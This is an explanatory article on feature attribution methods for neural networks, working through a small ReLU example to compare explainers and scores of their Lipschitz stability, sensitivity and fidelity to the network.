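# Scoring feature attributions for Lipschitz stability and for fidelity to the network

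## Feature attributions and the two questions asked of them

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a neural network, showing how much that input mattered to a particular prediction. If the network classifies photographs, the inputs are pixels and the prediction is a score for some label, such as "gazelle". If it rates loan applications, the inputs are things like income and outstanding debt. Attributions are part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. A method for computing attributions is called an *explainer*, and researchers have developed dozens. An explainer treats the trained network as a function from inputs to a score and returns a vector with one number per input.

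People use attributions to check what a network relies on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied its explainer to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the large attributions fell on what seemed to be lesions. The same explainer also exposed a fault in a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. These uses assume that an attribution reflects what the network relies on. That assumption may not hold, because different explainers often return different numbers for the same network and input.

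### Seven explainers on one small network

A reader can check most of what follows by hand on a network with two inputs:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)

This is a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which image networks use by the thousand. The output is zero until the inputs total 1, then rises one for one with the total. At the input (0.6, 0.5) the total is 1.1, so f = 0.1. How much did each input matter to that 0.1?

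One answer is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input when the others are held fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argued for it by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights. Their "saliency maps" use only the absolute value of each gradient entry. In the example, both inputs raise the score one for one, so the gradient is (1, 1).

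Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the feature, which here gives (0.6, 0.5). Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is bad in this case because the two entries predict a total drop of 1.1, but the output can fall by only 0.1 before it becomes constant.

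Setting a feature to zero replaces it with a *baseline*, a reference value that represents the feature's absence. Removing a feature requires such a value because a network can't process an image with a pixel missing. Sundararajan and colleagues liken this to how people blame a cause for an outcome, by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. They recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a network score near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros.

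Their explainer, Integrated Gradients, walks in a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature travelled:

IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x - x')) dα

Averaging the gradient along the path deals with regions where the network is flat. The one-input network 1 - max(0, 1 - x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire output. The average slope from 0 to 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the full output. In the two-input example, starting from (0, 0), the network is flat for the first ten elevenths of the path and has slope 1 in each feature for the rest. The average gradient is therefore 1/11 for each feature, and the attribution is about (0.055, 0.045).

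SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, applied this to images and saw little visible change in the result beyond 50 copies. If the noise on each input in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 76% of the copies fall where the network's output slopes and the rest fall where it is flat, so SmoothGrad gives (0.76, 0.76).

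Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and tracked the probability of the correct class. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and with the dog's ball still in view, the network's top guess became "tennis ball". Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set one feature at a time to zero and record the drop in the output. In the example, setting either input to zero takes the total below 1 and reduces the score from 0.1 to 0, so occlusion gives (0.1, 0.1).

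*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which learns a simple model of the network near one prediction. LIME switches off subsets of the input's features, records the network's output on each altered copy, and fits a (usually linear) model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution. The example has only four possible copies, and weighting them equally gives (0.05, 0.05). If the weight on the copy with both features off shrinks to zero while the other three weights stay equal, the coefficients rise to (0.1, 0.1).

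Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP applies the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features to the baseline one at a time. In the example, the first input added contributes nothing in either order, since neither 0.6 nor 0.5 reaches 1 alone, and the second contributes 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives the attribution (0.05, 0.05). Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets to evaluate, so SHAP has to approximate the Shapley values for most networks.

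| Explainer | Attribution at (0.6, 0.5), baseline zero | Sum | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | 2 | score per unit of input |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | (0.76, 0.76) | 1.52 | score per unit of input |
| Gradient times input | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | score |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.055, 0.045) | 0.1 | score |
| Occlusion | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | score |
| LIME, by weighting | (0.05, 0.05) to (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 to 0.2 | score |
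| SHAP | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.1 | score |

### No answer key

None of these calculations is wrong. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to x1, occlusion measures the effect of removing x1 alone, and the Shapley attribution is one way to split the 0.1 between the two inputs that produced it jointly. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that all seven explainers amount to approximations of the network near one input, over different neighbourhoods. It also reports that practitioners faced with conflicting attributions tend to choose by rules of thumb such as personal preference.

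The best-known candidate for a further condition that would single out the right vector is *completeness*, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Other papers call this property efficiency or summation to delta. In the example, the difference is 0.1 - 0 = 0.1. Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, because integrating the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input gives the total change in output. The Shapley value satisfies it too. Occlusion's attributions sum to more than 0.1, because the output needs both inputs and occlusion credits each with all of it. Completeness is also useful for checking the arithmetic. A computer approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the sum of the attributions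 with the true difference and adding steps if they are not close. Between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%.

But completeness constrains only the total. The vectors (0.05, 0.05) and (0.055, 0.045) both satisfy it, and so would (5, -4.9). The total depends on the baseline, and even when two baselines give the same total, the split can change. If the baseline in the example moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), where the output is also zero, both Integrated Gradients and SHAP return (0.1, 0), because x2 is already at its baseline value and x1 receives the whole attribution. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x1 × x2 and conclude that both answers are valid, each relative to its own baseline.

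Explainers can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x1, the smaller input, while the Shapley value attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. They had also looked for an experiment to settle such cases, but found none that could distinguish among faults in the explainer, faults in the network, and side effects of feeding the network altered inputs.

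So researchers have no list of correct attributions to grade explainers against. They can instead score an attribution on properties that a good one should have, and argue about which properties those are.

### Two kinds of unit

Some of the disagreement in the table comes only from a difference in units, which has to be resolved before scoring. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper has $1,000 here, a misprint), so the first now ranks higher. Both rankings are right, but they use different units. The gradient is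 a rate, in score per unit of input. Multiplying it by the input gives the contributions, which are in units of the score.

Ancona and colleagues call the per-unit kind "local" and the multiplied kind "global". These terms are awkward because elsewhere in the field a global explanation covers a whole dataset, while every attribution in the table concerns a single prediction. Gradients and SmoothGrad are per-unit. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP are already multiplied, and so is LIME when it works by switching features on and off. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is encoded as 0, gradient times input can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network depends on the ball.

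Scores compare explainers fairly only when the explainers are of the same kind. If the example's input shifts from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.61, 0.5), the gradient stays at (1, 1) while gradient times input moves to (0.61, 0.5). A stability score would favour the gradient, even though both explainers use the same slope from the same network. Fidelity scores have a similar problem. A formula that multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature makes sense for gradients but not for occlusion. When x1 falls by 0.6, occlusion measures a drop in the output of exactly 0.1, but the formula multiplies 0.1 by 0.6 and predicts a drop of 0.06.

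### Stability and fidelity

Researchers ask two questions about an attribution. The *stability* question is whether similar inputs get similar attributions. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image by adding noise too faint for a person to see, and the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated strongly even though the network classified the image correctly throughout. A user who saw two such attributions for what looks like the same picture would not know which to believe.

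The usual yardstick for stability comes from the *Lipschitz constant*. Draw the graph of a function of one variable, pick any two points on it, and join them with a straight line. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that the steepness of such a line never exceeds, whichever two points one picks. In other words, it is the smallest K for which

|g(a) - g(b)| ≤ K × |a - b|

holds for every a and b. For g(x) = max(0, x - 1) the constant is 1. Some functions have no finite constant: the square root gets steeper without limit as x approaches zero. With several inputs or outputs the definition is the same, except that distances between vectors replace the absolute values.

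An explainer is a function from inputs to attributions, so it can have its own Lipschitz constant. A small Lipschitz constant for the network does not guarantee a small one for the explainer. For example, the slope of max(0, x - 1) never exceeds 1, but it jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. Two inputs 0.001 apart on either side of x = 1 therefore get gradients that differ by 1, which is 1,000 times the distance between the inputs. This ratio grows without bound as the two inputs approach x = 1.

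The *fidelity* question is how well the attribution matches the network's behaviour; many papers call this faithfulness. In the running example, the answer depends on which behaviour is meant. The gradient exactly predicts the effect of raising x1 by 0.01, but it predicts that removing x1 will lower the output by 0.6 when the true drop is 0.1. Occlusion gives the exact drop for removing either input alone, but twice the true drop for removing both. The Shapley attribution gives the exact drop for removing both, but half the true drop for removing one. Stability also does not guarantee fidelity, since an explainer that returned the same vector for every input would have a Lipschitz constant of zero and could be wrong about the network everywhere.

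How convincing people find an explanation is separate from its stability and its fidelity to the network. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged attributions by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might accurately reflect how the network decides. Ancona and colleagues object that people favour explanations close to what they already expect over ones that may be more faithful to the network. For example, one of Sundararajan and colleagues' test images shows a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, and their attribution highlights pixels on both. Someone who wanted to see only the butterfly outlined would call that a mistake, but a faithful attribution would include the leaf if the network had learned to use it.

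## Measuring how much an attribution changes when the input barely changes

A Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, but we don't expect similar attributions for inputs as different as photographs of a dog and a lorry. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, therefore compared attributions only near a given input. They gave two reasons for wanting attributions to be stable there. An explanation that is valid at a point should stay roughly the same close by. Some people also want to use the explanation to predict what the network would do with a slightly different input, which only works if the explanation still applies to that input.

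### The local Lipschitz estimate

Their score is the *local Lipschitz estimate*. Write g(x) for the attribution that an explainer returns at the input x. Pick a radius r, search the inputs within r of x for the one whose attribution changes most per unit of distance moved, and report that ratio:

L(x) = max ‖g(x) - g(x')‖ / ‖x - x'‖, over all x' with ‖x - x'‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and a low score means a stable attribution. The reported score is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because any search tries a finite number of neighbours and may miss the worst one.

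The gradient of the running example, max(0, x1 + x2 - 1), is (1, 1) where the inputs total more than 1 and (0, 0) where they total less. The line between these regions is the network's kink. For the input (0.6, 0.5), the nearest point on the kink is (0.55, 0.45), which is 0.071 away. At radius 0.05, every neighbour has the gradient (1, 1), so the score is 0. At radius 0.1, the search can cross the kink, where both entries of the gradient drop from 1 to 0. The gradient then changes by √2, or 1.41, over a shortest distance of 0.071, so the score is 1.41 / 0.071 = 20.

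So the same explainer, on the same network and input, scores either 0, which is perfect, or 20. The score also has no upper bound. At the input (0.501, 0.5), the kink is 0.0007 away, and the gradient scores 2,000.

The worst neighbour is hard to find in practice. Most explainers can't be differentiated from end to end, so the search can't use gradient ascent on the ratio, and each neighbour it tries requires a full run of the explainer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next neighbour to try. They set the radius to 0.1 and allowed 200 runs per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

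Small steps make no sense for categorical data, since nothing lies between "married" and "single". For such cases the paper gives a weaker version of the score that searches only the other records in the dataset within the radius. This version is trivial to compute because there are finitely many candidates. But it depends on how densely the records are packed, and a record with no neighbour inside the radius gets no score.

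In the 2018 experiments, the authors used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests on tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. On COMPAS, a categorical dataset about US criminal defendants, they used the data-point version on about 600 test records. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they compared seven explainers on a convolutional network and found that slight noise barely moved the predicted probability but changed the attributions considerably, and dramatically for LIME and occlusion. In their most striking example, a photograph of a bull mastiff, the worst perturbation they found moved a ResNet image classifier's probability for the correct breed from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the saliency map markedly. The search was too slow to repeat on many photographs of that size, so this example doesn't establish how common such cases are.

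Explainers that probe the network with altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, were less stable overall than those based on gradients. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP does not explain this, because fewer tries tend to find a lower maximum, which should have made them look more stable. Randomness inside these explainers may explain part of the difference, as discussed below.

### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

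Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division. Their *max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the attribution within the radius, however short the move that caused it:

S_max(x) = max ‖g(x) - g(x')‖, over all x' with ‖x - x'‖ ≤ r

For the gradient in the example, max-sensitivity is 0 at radius 0.05 and 1.41 at radius 0.1. It stays at 1.41 for every larger radius and for inputs much closer to the kink. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the borders between its linear pieces. As with max(0, x - 1), the ratio grows without limit as two inputs on opposite sides of a border approach each other, but the jump stays the same size. Max-sensitivity is finite for any explainer whose attributions are bounded.

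Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the jump moves credit from one input to the other. Their function's gradient is (1, 0) at the point (20, 11.9) and (0, 1) at (20, 12.1), although its outputs are almost the same, 16 and 16.1. The gradient changes by 1.41 over a distance of 0.2, so the ratio is about 7. For two points only 0.002 apart across the same border, the change would be the same and the ratio would be about 700.

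Max-sensitivity is at most L(x) × r, because no change can exceed the largest ratio times the largest distance. In the example, this bound is 20 × 0.1 = 2. Max-sensitivity is also easier than L(x) to estimate from random neighbours. Any neighbour beyond the kink gives a change of exactly 1.41, but the ratio ranges from 14.1 to 20, depending on the neighbour's distance from x.

*Average sensitivity* replaces the largest change with the mean change over neighbours drawn from some probability distribution. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define both scores and let the user choose how to measure distance between inputs and between attributions. In the example, if all points of the disc of radius 0.1 are equally likely, 9% of them lie beyond the kink, so the average sensitivity is 9% of 1.41, or 0.13.

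An explainer can do well on one of these scores and badly on the other. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) measured both on five image networks in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a lower average sensitivity than SmoothGrad on all five networks but a higher max-sensitivity on four of them. On VGG16, for instance, VarGrad had an average sensitivity of 0.60 and a max-sensitivity of 0.95, against 0.78 and 0.91 for SmoothGrad.

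The gap between average sensitivity and max-sensitivity can be far wider on tabular data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) scored three explainers on 32 datasets, with 20 random neighbours per input. For Feature Ablation, a form of occlusion that replaces each feature with its mean, average sensitivity never exceeded 0.86 in one group of results, but max-sensitivity reached 72.6. These scores can't come from the same 20 neighbours, because a largest change of 72.6 would make the average at least 3.6. They must come from separate draws or differ in some other setting. Even so, their advice to report both measures is sound, since a low average can hide a rare, very large change.

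### Dividing by the change in the network

The distance between two inputs doesn't measure how differently the network processes them. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* with a small network trained to separate two classes of points. Some neighbours of a test point kept its predicted class, but their internal representations resembled those of the other class. The authors argue that an attribution *should* change where the network's behaviour changes, and that the local Lipschitz estimate penalises it for doing so.

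They propose three *relative stability* scores. Each takes the worst neighbour and has the same numerator, the length of the vector of percentage changes in the attribution, (g(x) - g(x')) / g(x), computed entry by entry. The denominators differ:

- Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer.
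- Relative output stability divides by the plain change in the logits, the network's raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities.

A small floor keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Higher values mean less stable attributions, despite the names.

In the example, crossing the kink reduces each entry of the gradient by 100%, so the numerator is 1.41. The output falls from 0.1 to 0, so relative output stability is 1.41 / 0.1 = 14.1. The network's only hidden unit is also its output, and it falls by 100%, so relative representation stability is 1.41 / 1 = 1.41. The smallest percentage change in the input that reaches the kink has length 0.128, so relative input stability is 1.41 / 0.128 = 11.0.

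| Score for the gradient at (0.6, 0.5) | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0 | 20 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0 | 1.41 |
| Average sensitivity, uniform over the disc | 0 | 0.13 |
| Relative input stability | 0 | 11.0 |
| Relative representation stability | 0 | 1.41 |
| Relative output stability | 0 | 14.1 |

Percentage changes make explainers with very different scales comparable, but they are undefined when an attribution contains a zero, as at (0.4, 0.5), where the gradient is (0, 0). The floor in the published formulas applies only to the denominator, so anyone implementing these scores needs another rule for the numerator.

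Agarwal and colleagues compared six explainers and a control that assigned importance at random. They used three tabular datasets, on credit, bail and income, with 100 test points from each and 50 neighbours per point. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output scores, ahead of the others by an average of 12.7%. For every explainer, the median input score was lower than the other two medians. They attribute this to the input differences in the input score's denominator. Comparing one explainer's low input score with another's high output score therefore doesn't show that the first is better.

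The paper also proves bounds relating the three scores. Relative input stability is at most relative representation stability times a constant that includes the Lipschitz constant of the layers between the input and the representation. A similar bound links the representation score to the output score. The first bound held in all the paper's tests but was loose, averaging 233% above the measured value.

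### Settings that move the score

A catalogue kept by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists 19 papers with scores of this general type. The scores differ mainly in which inputs they count as similar, and that choice can matter more than the choice of explainer.

The radius is the most obvious one. In the example, the score jumps when the radius exceeds 0.071, but for a real network nobody knows in advance where the kinks are. Detecting such a jump requires scores at several radii.

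The score depends just as much on how thoroughly bad neighbours are searched for. At radius 0.1, a sample of 20 random neighbours misses the far side of the kink about 15% of the time, and a sample of 50 misses it about 1% of the time. At radius 0.072, only about one neighbour in 700 lies beyond the kink, so a sample of 50 misses it 93% of the time and gives a perfect score of 0. For the same radius and distance to the kink, the share of neighbours beyond it shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. *SAFARI* (2022) therefore treats bad neighbours as rare events and uses two methods to search for them. One is a genetic algorithm, which breeds successive generations of neighbours from the worst found so far. The other estimates the probability of a bad neighbour by breaking the rare event into a chain of more common ones. Another probabilistic score, astuteness, is the probability that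 the distance between two nearby inputs' attributions is within a set multiple of the distance between the inputs. When two papers report different values, the higher one may only reflect a more thorough search.

The estimate also depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched a box, in which every feature may move by up to r at once, because a box is easier to search than a ball. Yeh and colleagues also used a box, following the custom of research on adversarial attacks. A box of radius 0.051 around (0.6, 0.5) has a corner just beyond the kink, so the gradient's local Lipschitz estimate is 20, while a disc of the same radius doesn't reach the kink and gives an estimate of 0. The gap between a box's corners and a ball of the same radius grows with the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the corner of a box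 of radius 0.1 is almost 39 from the centre in a straight line.

Many scores count only neighbours that keep the original prediction. Agarwal and colleagues require the same predicted class, and Bhatt and colleagues require the same model output. Suppose the example network decides loans and approves any applicant with an output above 0. It then rejects every neighbour beyond the kink, so the same-class rule excludes those neighbours and the gradient scores 0 at any radius. If the cut-off for approval is 0.2 instead, the network rejects both the original applicant and the neighbours beyond the kink, so those neighbours count and the score remains 20.

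Scale affects every score that uses plain differences. Dividing an attribution by ten doesn't change how it ranks the features, but it makes the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity ten times lower, which counts as better. The local Lipschitz estimate also depends on the units of the input, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless. Converting every input from dollars to cents makes all distances between inputs 100 times larger. The estimate then falls by a factor of 100 for an explainer whose attributions are in units of the network's output, and by a factor of 10,000 for the gradient, whose entries also shrink by a factor of 100.

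The usual remedy is to rescale every attribution to length 1 before measuring sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues did. The distance between two attributions then depends only on the angle between them. It is 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For gradient times input, their average max-sensitivity was 0.56 on MNIST and 1.16 on ImageNet photographs, which corresponds to angles of about 33 and 71 degrees. The worst of 50 random neighbours on ImageNet therefore had an attribution that pointed in a largely different direction. Rescaling hides changes in length alone, such as from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and can't be applied to the vector (0, 0).

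Some of the benchmark results probably reflect differences in the scale of the attributions. Pereira and colleagues found LIME much steadier than Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model. In one group of results, LIME's average sensitivity was 0.18 and Kernel SHAP's was 1.36. But their LIME added Gaussian noise to the features and fitted slopes, which are attributions per unit of a feature, while Kernel SHAP returned contributions measured from a baseline.

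Text requires its own definition of a neighbour. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, studied models that predict deaths in hospital from clinical notes. They gave each word a 10% chance of being replaced by one of the ten words closest to it in a numerical representation of word meaning. They discarded altered notes more than 0.25 from the original and kept the worst of 15 for each note.

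One of Naylor and colleagues' models was a logistic regression, whose exact contributions can be read from its coefficients. These exact attributions had a local Lipschitz estimate of 1.84, while SHAP's approximation scored 0.41 and LIME's 1.08. With a second transparent model, the exact attributions scored 2.10 and SHAP's 0.40. Differences in scale may account for some of this, but the exact attributions still scored worse than the approximations. An explainer that returned the same vector for every note would have scored better than all of them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had warned that no single value of the estimate is ideal and used it only to compare explainers. Naylor and colleagues' result shows that even in a comparison, the lower score need not belong to the better attribution.

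### Comparing rankings instead of numbers

People often look only at the few features with the largest attributions. Rank-based scores compare these features directly and are unaffected by rescaling an attribution. The most common is *top-k overlap*, the share of the k highest-ranked features that stay in the top k after the input changes. Other scores use Spearman and Kendall rank correlations, which compare two complete orderings.

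A rank score can disagree completely with a distance. In the running example, the gradient is (1, 1) on one side of the kink and (0, 0) on the other, so its two entries are tied on both sides. If ties are broken the same way each time, the ranking never changes, and the gradient looks perfectly stable even though its local Lipschitz estimate at the same radius is 20.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, show the opposite failure, in which a small distance hides a change in the top features. They start from an attribution over six personal features:

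(1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2)

One altered version, (0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), is 0.60 away from the original and keeps the same top three features. Another, (1.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2), is slightly closer at 0.58, but the fourth feature replaces the second in the top three. In their image example, the closer altered attribution shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one shared 92%.

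Overlap also doesn't show when two features are close to swapping ranks, because their attributions can be almost equal without affecting it. Chen and colleagues therefore define *ranking thickness*, which averages the gap between two features' attributions along the straight line from the input to a random neighbour, then over many neighbours, and finally over every pair of one top-k feature and one feature outside the top k. A large thickness means that the top features' attributions stay well above the rest. Thickness depends on the size of the gap, so it is again sensitive to scale, but in the opposite direction. Multiplying an attribution by ten makes it look ten times more stable.

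Top-k overlap can be too strict for images. If every highlighted pixel moves one place to the left, the overlap may drop sharply even though a person would see the same picture. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) tested Integrated Gradients against perturbations designed to push pixels out of the top k. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, only about 40% of the top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100. When they also counted pixels that landed within one place of an original top pixel, diagonals included, the figure rose above 90%. They conclude that the usual scores make attributions look more fragile than they are, and they define more tolerant rank correlations, computed after averaging each attribution over a small window.

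The tolerance also raises the score that unrelated attributions would get. Two random sets of 100 pixels in a 784-pixel MNIST image would share about 13% of their members exactly, but roughly 70% with a tolerance of one pixel. Real attributions are clustered, so their chance level will differ, but a score of 90% is less impressive if chance gives around 70%. The paper's survey of human viewers does not settle the matter either, because it counted every response in favour of the tolerant score except a preference for the original map over the perturbed one. Counted this way, 70% of responses agreed with the tolerant score and 30% with plain overlap.

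### Variation between runs on the same input

In this literature, "stability" can also mean that an explainer returns the same attribution when someone runs it twice on the *same* input. The gradient always does, but LIME and most versions of SHAP use randomly altered copies of the input, so their results vary from run to run.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much of a ranking stays stable despite this variation. They run the explainer 50 times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and compute the distance between any two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and means two standard deviations apart have a distance of about 0.81. An explainer is *k-stable* at an input if the top k features are all separated by at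 least a chosen threshold, so k is the number of top ranks a user can trust. On random forests, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every input tested in two of four datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two.

This seems to contradict Pereira and colleagues, who found LIME steadier than Kernel SHAP, but they compared attributions between neighbouring inputs. They also ran Kernel SHAP with only 200 altered copies per input, on datasets with an average of 93 features and as many as 1,776, so run-to-run noise may have contributed to its poor result.

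Run-to-run noise especially inflates the local Lipschitz estimate. As a neighbour moves closer to the input, the distance in the denominator shrinks towards zero, but the difference between two noisy attributions does not, so the ratio can become very large even if the explainer's average attribution hardly changes. This may partly explain why LIME and SHAP did badly in the 2018 experiments. A simple check is to run the explainer several times on the unchanged input. If those attributions already differ by 0.5, a max-sensitivity of 0.6 may be mostly noise.

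## Telling an unstable explainer from an unstable network

If an explainer returns the same attribution for an input on every run, a bad stability score can still have two causes. The explainer may turn small differences between inputs into large differences between attributions, or the network's output may change sharply near that input, in which case the attribution should change too. One way to tell is to divide the change in the network's output by the distance from the input to each neighbour used in the stability score.

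By this measure the running example, max(0, x1 + x2 - 1), changes slowly. Its steepest gradient, (1, 1), has length 1.41, so the output never moves by more than 1.41 per unit of distance. Yet at (0.6, 0.5) and radius 0.1, the local Lipschitz estimate is 20 for the gradient and 1 for the Shapley attribution. The network and the neighbours are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the explainer. The Shapley value splits the output equally wherever both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so if the output changes by 1.41, each entry changes by 0.71 and the whole vector by 1.

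The kink is still a property of the network, though. Some explainers are sensitive to how steep the network's output is, and others to how quickly its slope changes. SHAP and occlusion compare outputs, so they are sensitive to steepness, while the gradient is sensitive to changes in slope. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives a limit on how fast the gradient can change for a one-layer network H(w · x), where w holds the weights and H is the activation function. Per unit of distance, the gradient changes by at most the largest curvature of H times the squared length of w. A ReLU has infinite curvature at its corner, so the running example has no finite limit. Rounding the corner with a softplus function of sharpness 10 gives a peak curvature of 2.5 and a limit of 2.5 × 2 = 5, and the output is still never steeper than 1.41.

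A steady prediction is poor evidence of a steady attribution. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) correlated prediction stability with attribution stability across inputs to tree-based models. The two shared about 52% of their variance for random forests but only 11% to 20% for gradient-boosted trees, and many inputs kept their prediction while the attribution shifted. A confident prediction is no better as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran SHAP on fixed models and found that even for predictions above 90% or below 10%, feature rankings could differ between runs about as much as random rankings do. Its explanation is that attributions are tiny where the model is flat, so slight noise reorders them.

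Swapping explainers gives more direct evidence. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) scored two explainers on several image networks by how much the highlighted regions overlapped. The two scores differed by only about 0.01 on DenseNet201, but were 0.52 and 0.38 on ResNet50V2. The paper attributes the ResNet50V2 result to the network because both scores are low, but the gap of 0.14 suggests that the explainer contributed too.

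### Splitting one change into two parts

For some explainers, we can calculate how much of a change in attribution comes from the network and how much from the explainer. In the running example, Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the inputs, so at (0.6, 0.5) x1 gets 54.5% of 0.1. If x1 rises to 0.65, the output rises to 0.15 and x1's share rises to 56.5%, so x1's attribution grows by 0.030. Of that growth, 0.027 comes from the network's larger output at the old share, and only 0.003 comes from the change in share.

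Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, make the same split for explainers that follow a path from a baseline to the input. At each small step along the path, the explainer uses a set of weights to divide the change in output among the features. When the input moves, these changes in output may differ, which they call the model response, or the weights may differ, which they call weight variation.

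Their own explainer, ERIG, computes the weights from the squared gradient entries. It divides the entries by a temperature τ, exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a small change of length h in the input, they prove approximate bounds on both parts:

model response ≤ (L + ½GD) × h

weight variation ≤ L²GD × h / (2τ)

L is the Lipschitz constant of the network, G is the Lipschitz constant of its gradient, and D is the distance from the baseline. Raising τ shrinks only the bound on weight variation. In the running example, the two gradient entries are always equal, so ERIG, like SHAP, gives each input half the output. The whole change in attribution is therefore model response, but the bounds are useless in this example because G is infinite.

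On eleven image networks, ERIG was on average about 47 times more stable than the next-best explainer and roughly level with it on fidelity. As τ grows, though, the weights approach equality, which makes the attributions steadier but less informative about which pixels mattered. The fidelity scores in this comparison used only the ranking of the pixels and ignored magnitude, as Myana and colleagues acknowledge, so they could not detect nearly equal weights.

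### Astuteness

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, relate the stability of an explainer to that of the network across a whole dataset. They draw pairs of inputs from the data and keep those no more than r apart. The explainer's *astuteness* is the share of these pairs with attributions within λ times the inputs' distance:

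A(r, λ) = P( ‖g(x) - g(x')‖ ≤ λ‖x - x'‖ ), given ‖x - x'‖ ≤ r

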